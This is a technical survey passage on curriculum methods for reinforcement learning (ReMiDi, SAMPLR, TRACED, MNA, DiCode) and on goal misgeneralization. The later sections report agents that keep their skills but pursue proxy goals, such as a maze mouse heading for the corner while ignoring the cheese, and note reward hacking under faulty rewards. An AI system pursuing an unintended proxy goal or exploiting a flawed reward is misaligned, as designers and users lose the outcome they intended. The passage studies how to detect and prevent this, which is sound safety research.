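An agent can stop learning even when regret is estimated perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent must turn left or right without seeing the goal, for a return of 1 or −1, much like the choice between the two unmarked doors in the warehouse. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee less. Ordinary mazes give a return of at most 0.9, so their regret is always lower. The adversary therefore chooses only T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

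Their solution is to settle the levels with the largest regret first and then move on:

1. Train the agent against a regret-maximizing adversary until its largest regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels this adversary chose.
3. Start a new adversary that chooses among the remaining levels, and train the agent only in situations that it can tell apart from the earlier ones.
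4. Repeat until the adversaries have covered every level.

The final policy still minimizes the largest regret over all levels. No round increases the largest regret in the remaining levels, because the agent could always keep its previous policy. The practical version, ReMiDi, trains for a fixed number of steps per round and stops after a few rounds.

One test has 64 levers, of which one is correct. The adversary decides whether the agent can see which one, and rewards are ten times as large in levels where the answer is hidden. A random guess has an expected regret of about 19.7 in a hidden level, while no mistake in a visible level can have a regret above 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Both it and ReMiDi picked the right lever about once in 64 tries in those levels, but when the answer was visible, ReMiDi always succeeded and robust PLR failed.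 In a similar test with simulated robots, ReMiDi's average return was 257 on a four-legged robot and 344 on a two-legged walker, compared with −50 and 126 for robust PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy can avoid. They acknowledge that unavoidable regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because crude regret estimates are less likely to lead the adversary to levels that have it. Better estimates could therefore make the problem worse. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, which is easy in a small maze but hard in most simulators.

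### Wrong beliefs about hidden facts

Choosing levels for their high regret also changes how often the agent meets each kind of level. This does little harm if the agent can see which kind it is in, but otherwise it learns the wrong probabilities for the kinds of level.

Suppose the warehouse robot can't sense its grip. Fast has high regret on damp floors, so the adversary starts to present dry and damp floors equally often. Careful then averages 6 in training and Fast averages 5, so the robot learns to drive like Careful. On the real floors, which are mostly dry, it averages 6.35 instead of 8.0.

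*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift and corrects it with SAMPLR, an extension of robust PLR. SAMPLR still picks levels from which the agent can learn a lot, but it trains the agent on artificial transitions in which the hidden facts occur as often as they do in reality. In the paper's experiments, this gave more robust policies than methods without the correction. To use SAMPLR, the designer must know the real frequencies and be able to reset the simulator to any configuration. The adversary must also offer every kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that it may not, because it can choose only levels with unavoidable regret.

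Whether the shift needs correcting depends on the objective. A designer minimising maximum regret wants the robot to plan for the least favourable distribution, in which the floor is damp with probability 3/8. SAMPLR suits a designer who trusts the real frequencies and chooses levels only to train the robot better for those frequencies.

### Newer regret estimates

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's procedure but changes how levels are scored. It trains a model to predict the next state and adds the model's average error to positive value loss, on the grounds that an agent probably has more to learn from a level whose dynamics it doesn't understand. It also gives priority to levels that seem to help the agent with others, measured by how much the estimated regret of the replayed levels falls in the next round. This measure is rough because every level in a batch gets the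 same credit for the fall.

On 12 mazes that the agents had not trained on, averaged over ten seeds, the results were as follows:

| Method | Policy updates | Mazes solved | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACED | 10,000 | 66% | 13.8 |
| ACCEL | 10,000 | 54% | 12.9 |
| ACCEL | 20,000 | 60% | 26.6 |
| Robust PLR | 20,000 | 65% | 31.8 |
| Domain randomization | 20,000 | 41% | 12.4 |

TRACED's advantage is mainly that it learns faster, since robust PLR nearly matches it after twice as many updates. In a task of walking over rough ground, TRACED averaged a return of 90 after 10,000 updates, compared with 50 for ACCEL. TRACED roughly matched SFL in a navigation task with several robots, though with only three seeds.

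It isn't clear which of the two changes helps more. In one of Cho and colleagues' comparisons, removing the prediction error lowers the share of mazes solved from 70% to 40%, while removing the reward for helping with other levels lowers it only to 65%. In another comparison, which appears to use the same settings, the corresponding figures are 60% and 50%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction error also brings back the problem of the coin toss, because no model can predict random transitions accurately.

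Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look for moments when the agent had a good chance and wasted it. Suppose a maze pays 1 at the goal, without discounting. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.9 when the agent enters the right corridor, and 0.2 after it turns back. If the maze is deterministic and the predictions are correct, another policy could repeat the moves into the corridor and then carry on as the agent usually does from there, for an average return of 0.9. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.4. In general,

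$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\left[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^tV(s_t)\right]-V(s_0).$$

If the agent doesn't reach the goal in a run, positive value loss at $\lambda=1$ is zero for that run, and MaxMC detects no regret unless an earlier run succeeded. The new estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), averages versions of this bound over different starting points and numbers of steps. An overly optimistic critic could give unsolvable levels high scores, so MNA gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes hard levels until the agent first solves them.

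Mead and colleagues combine MNA with a generator, DEGen, that builds a maze while the agent explores it. PAIRED's adversary gets a single reward after building a whole level, so training has to determine which of its many choices mattered. DEGen builds only what the agent is about to see, so it gets a reward for each choice almost immediately.

In ordinary mazes, MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL, and DEGen performed about as well as they did with MNA. The methods differed more in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way and the agent must first find a key. Few random mazes require the key. PLR did very badly with the older estimates, SFL also did poorly, and PLR with MNA was the best of the methods that rely on random levels. DEGen did better still, and its lead grew with the size of the maze. But every method received the same number of policy updates, and DEGen takes about four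 times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, which is hard to justify in small mazes.

### Levels written as code

Random generation and small edits can only rearrange what the simulator's parameters describe. In DiCode, the method of *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a large language model writes each new level as a Python program. The agent is learning Craftax, a survival game in which it has to gather resources and make tools before it can explore deeper floors. Each cycle has four steps:

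1. Pick a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing offspring it mostly fails, favouring high learnability.
2. Give the language model a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and ask it to describe a new level.
3. Have the model turn the description into code, which can change the map, the agent's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. Discard programs that don't run.
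4. Train on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the simulation budget.

Early levels might include ready-made workstations and plenty of iron. Later levels remove these and add monsters. After two billion training steps, DiCode's average return in unseen Craftax worlds was 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative. DiCode agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained with the other methods never did.

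The strongest alternative was ordinary training on random Craftax worlds, so PLR and SFL gained nothing over having no curriculum. They could choose only among random maps, whereas DiCode could also change the rules and the starting equipment. Most of DiCode's advantage comes from being able to make these changes. When the language model could set only the goal of each level, the return fell to 42.8. The model also needs information about the agent's performance, since the return was 41.1 without the parent level and the success rates. Choosing parent levels at random still gave a return of 46.4, but success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%.

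DiCode optimizes average return in one game, with no claim about the largest regret. Because it uses learnability, it can keep returning to levels that the agent wins half the time by luck. The paper suggests checking whether the success rate is still changing, which would give a low priority to levels decided purely by chance.

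## Regret objectives and the learning of unintended goals

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it has learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe agents that keep their abilities in unfamiliar situations but pursue a goal the designer didn't intend. For example, a robot on a new floor might still steer around every shelf but take its box to the wrong place. This is different from losing an ability, as when the robot bumps into the shelves.

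In the standard example, a designer rewards a mouse in a maze for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. Going to the corner therefore earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese, which makes it a proxy goal. If the cheese is later somewhere else, a mouse that learned the proxy still runs efficiently to the corner, even though the cheese is not there.

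### Rare levels and near-optimal averages

Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall short on the intended goal. In an ordinary level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return on the intended goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible.

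Suppose separating levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels. The rest are ordinary, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so suppose it finds a policy whose average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. By the first theorem, if $\alpha\le\epsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average return in deployment.

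The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the average loss of a mouse that ignores the cheese is well within the allowed error. If every level used is a separating level with $C=0.9$, the same mouse loses more than 0.9.

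The theorem proves only that average-case training may end with such a policy. Whether this happens depends on which near-optimal policies the network tends to learn.

### A guarantee for every mixture of levels

The second theorem concerns policies whose largest regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Because the policy can observe the level, the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A near-optimal policy therefore has

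$$\text{Regret}(\pi,c)\le\epsilon\ \text{ in every level }c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_c q(c)\,\text{Regret}(\pi,c)\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every distribution }q.$$

It doesn't matter how rare the levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal are, and the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is. The policy may still favour the proxy where doing so loses no more than $\epsilon$ in return.

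An error of $\epsilon$ in the largest regret is much harder to achieve than an error of $\epsilon$ in the average, so the theorems do not compare the two objectives on equal terms. By the bound given earlier, an average-case policy would also be safe if its average regret were small enough. But with $\alpha=0.001$, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 in the separating levels requires an overall average regret of at most 0.00001. The practical argument for minimax regret is that the adversary gives the agent many more separating levels to learn from.

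Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best return on every distribution over the levels is within $\epsilon$ of minimax regret. A designer who wants protection against every shift in that distribution therefore needs a minimax-regret policy, whatever method they use to find it.

Two extensions weaken the bound. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the largest, the bound becomes $\epsilon+\eta$. If the agent can't see which level it is in, the bound grows by the difference between the smallest achievable maximum regret and the least regret achievable on the levels in use. Unavoidable regret in some levels can therefore allow the agent to pursue the proxy in others, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the refinement by Beukman and colleagues as a remedy.

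The worst-case objective gives no comparable protection, because its adversary favours unsolvable mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by making the adversary minimize return instead of maximizing regret. Under most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

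### Three grid worlds

The main experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, then tested the trained agents on separating levels. The last column gives the approximate share that domain randomization needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
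|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys too | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a sensible habit when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

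Below these shares, the randomized agents kept their abilities but learned the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary levels, but in separating levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

Robust level replay and ACCEL, which also edits stored levels, mostly did better. In Cheese in the Corner, both avoided the problem when 1% of levels were separating, and some versions did so at lower shares. Their adversaries selected separating levels far more often than random sampling would, consistent with the theory. The most successful version, ACCEL with exact regret, was very robust in all three environments at every positive share of separating levels tested. Maps of performance by cheese position still showed that some regret-trained agents failed to collect the cheese in certain places.

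The regret methods took about twice as long to train because they run extra episodes to score levels. Longer training only partly closes the gap between randomization and the regret methods. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended randomization's training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three seeds. The agent gradually learned the right goal when 0.1% of levels were separating, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret methods did after 200 million steps.

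The 10% and 1% thresholds are specific to these set-ups. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in one. With one layer each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra dish layers made domain randomization much more likely to learn the proxy but had little effect on the regret methods.

### How estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

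In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. It estimated regret, much as MaxMC does, by subtracting the current agent's average return from the highest return so far in the level, so the estimate worked only if some run had already gone well. An agent often opens several chests by chance when the maze has ten, but rarely when it has three.

Suppose the best possible return is 3 chests in both kinds of level, ignoring discounting. In an ordinary level the agent averages 2.5 and has once opened 3, so its estimated regret is 0.5, which is correct. In a separating level it always opens 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary therefore chooses the ordinary level. ACCEL then makes edited copies of that level, which may be why the bias harmed ACCEL more than it harmed level replay.

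To get exact regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best possible return by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. ACCEL then found the levels that separate the intended goal from hoarding keys, and the agent learned to stop hoarding. The agent, the editing rules and the training levels were the same as before, so the regret estimate had caused the earlier failure.

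Mead and colleagues didn't test their newer estimate, MNA, on unintended goals. It may not help once an agent has firmly learned a proxy goal because, like learnability, it ignores levels the agent has never solved. Those would include a maze where the mouse has always run past the cheese to the corner.

### Levels that training can't reach

The second theorem covers only distributions over levels available to the adversary. If every available level is ordinary, a policy that pursues the proxy has zero regret in all of them, so it is optimal under the minimax-regret objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization.

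In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse's starting place but never the cheese. When the generator produced no separating levels, these edits couldn't create any, and the agents learned the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place, and ACCEL learned the right goal even when the generator always put the cheese in the corner. The designer had to build a simulator in which the cheese could move, but didn't have to suspect the corner in particular.

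Training may not need to cover every cheese position. In another experiment, the separating levels used in training placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Regret-based agents sometimes learned to find it throughout the maze, while randomized agents did badly whatever the size of the square. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because the test included levels that never appeared in training.

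### Rewards in unusual levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on separating levels, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. Suppose a camera rewards the mouse whenever it stands in the top-left corner, because the cheese was there when the designer installed the camera. Leaving the corner to reach the cheese would then incur regret, and the adversary would train the mouse to stay in the corner.

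They also argue that minimax regret should work better as AI systems improve, because more capable systems make better adversaries. This is a good reason to expect progress in finding rare levels. A better adversary doesn't help when the reward is faulty, since it would also be quicker to find the levels where the mistake matters most.

One response is to treat the reward as uncertain too. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. In the maze, rewards for the corner and for the cheese are almost perfectly correlated, so the set could contain both. The mouse would then have a reason to visit both places, which takes longer but avoids the risk of pursuing only the wrong goal.

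### Which goal comes first

Two studies from 2026 help to explain why agents learn proxies. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse in a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In 40% to 70% of levels the cheese was in a random place, and in the rest it was in the corner. The mouse typically learned in three stages:

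1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The changes between stages were abrupt. At each one, regret fell and a measure of the policy's complexity rose, from an average of 28 to 126 and then 329. Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory of an idealized Bayesian learner. If a simple policy has $\delta G$ more regret than a complex one and $\delta\lambda$ less complexity, the learner prefers the simple policy after $n$ runs as long as

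$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

With $\delta\lambda=200$ and $\delta G=0.01$, the idealized learner favors the simple policy until about 250,000 runs. Regret here is averaged over training levels, and heading for the corner adds no regret when the cheese is there. So if separating levels become ten times rarer, $\delta G$ falls to 0.001 and the switch comes only after about 3 million runs. This suggests why average-case training leads to the proxy in particular when separating levels are rare, which the first theorem leaves open. An adversary that picks separating levels more often should make the switch happen earlier. However, the link between this idealized learner and ordinary gradient training is still unproven.

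Goals learned early can also persist. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours. Most agents were trained on one object and then on another. Each agent was then offered 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, and a simple ranking of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second, and they learned to value the second object's new feature much less if the two objects shared a feature. An adversary that finds separating levels only late in training may therefore have to overcome a goal the agent has already learned.

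Neither study uses a regret-maximizing adversary in training, so neither replicates the comparison with domain randomization. The work by Elliott and colleagues isn't fully independent, since Matthew Farrugia-Roberts is an author of both maze papers.

### Low regret and harm

Regret also can't distinguish a harmful wrong goal from a merely wasteful one. Suppose the best possible return is 10 and the agent earns 4. Its regret is 6 whether the return without the agent would have been 0, in which case the agent helped, or 9, in which case it did harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore use the return without any agent as the threshold for harm.

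They measure the degree of harm against a second reference point, the return from a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the return is 9 without an agent and −91 from such events, an agent that earns 8 has lost 1% of the difference, perhaps by breaking a vase, and one that earns −41 has lost half of it.

If the agent could have done nothing, a regret of at most $\epsilon$ rules out serious harm when $\epsilon$ is small enough, because the agent's return is then at most $\epsilon$ below the return from doing nothing. When training can't bring regret that low, a missed benefit of 6 and damage of 6 count equally under minimax regret. The baseline regret of Petrik and colleagues would distinguish the two if the baseline were not deploying an agent at all.
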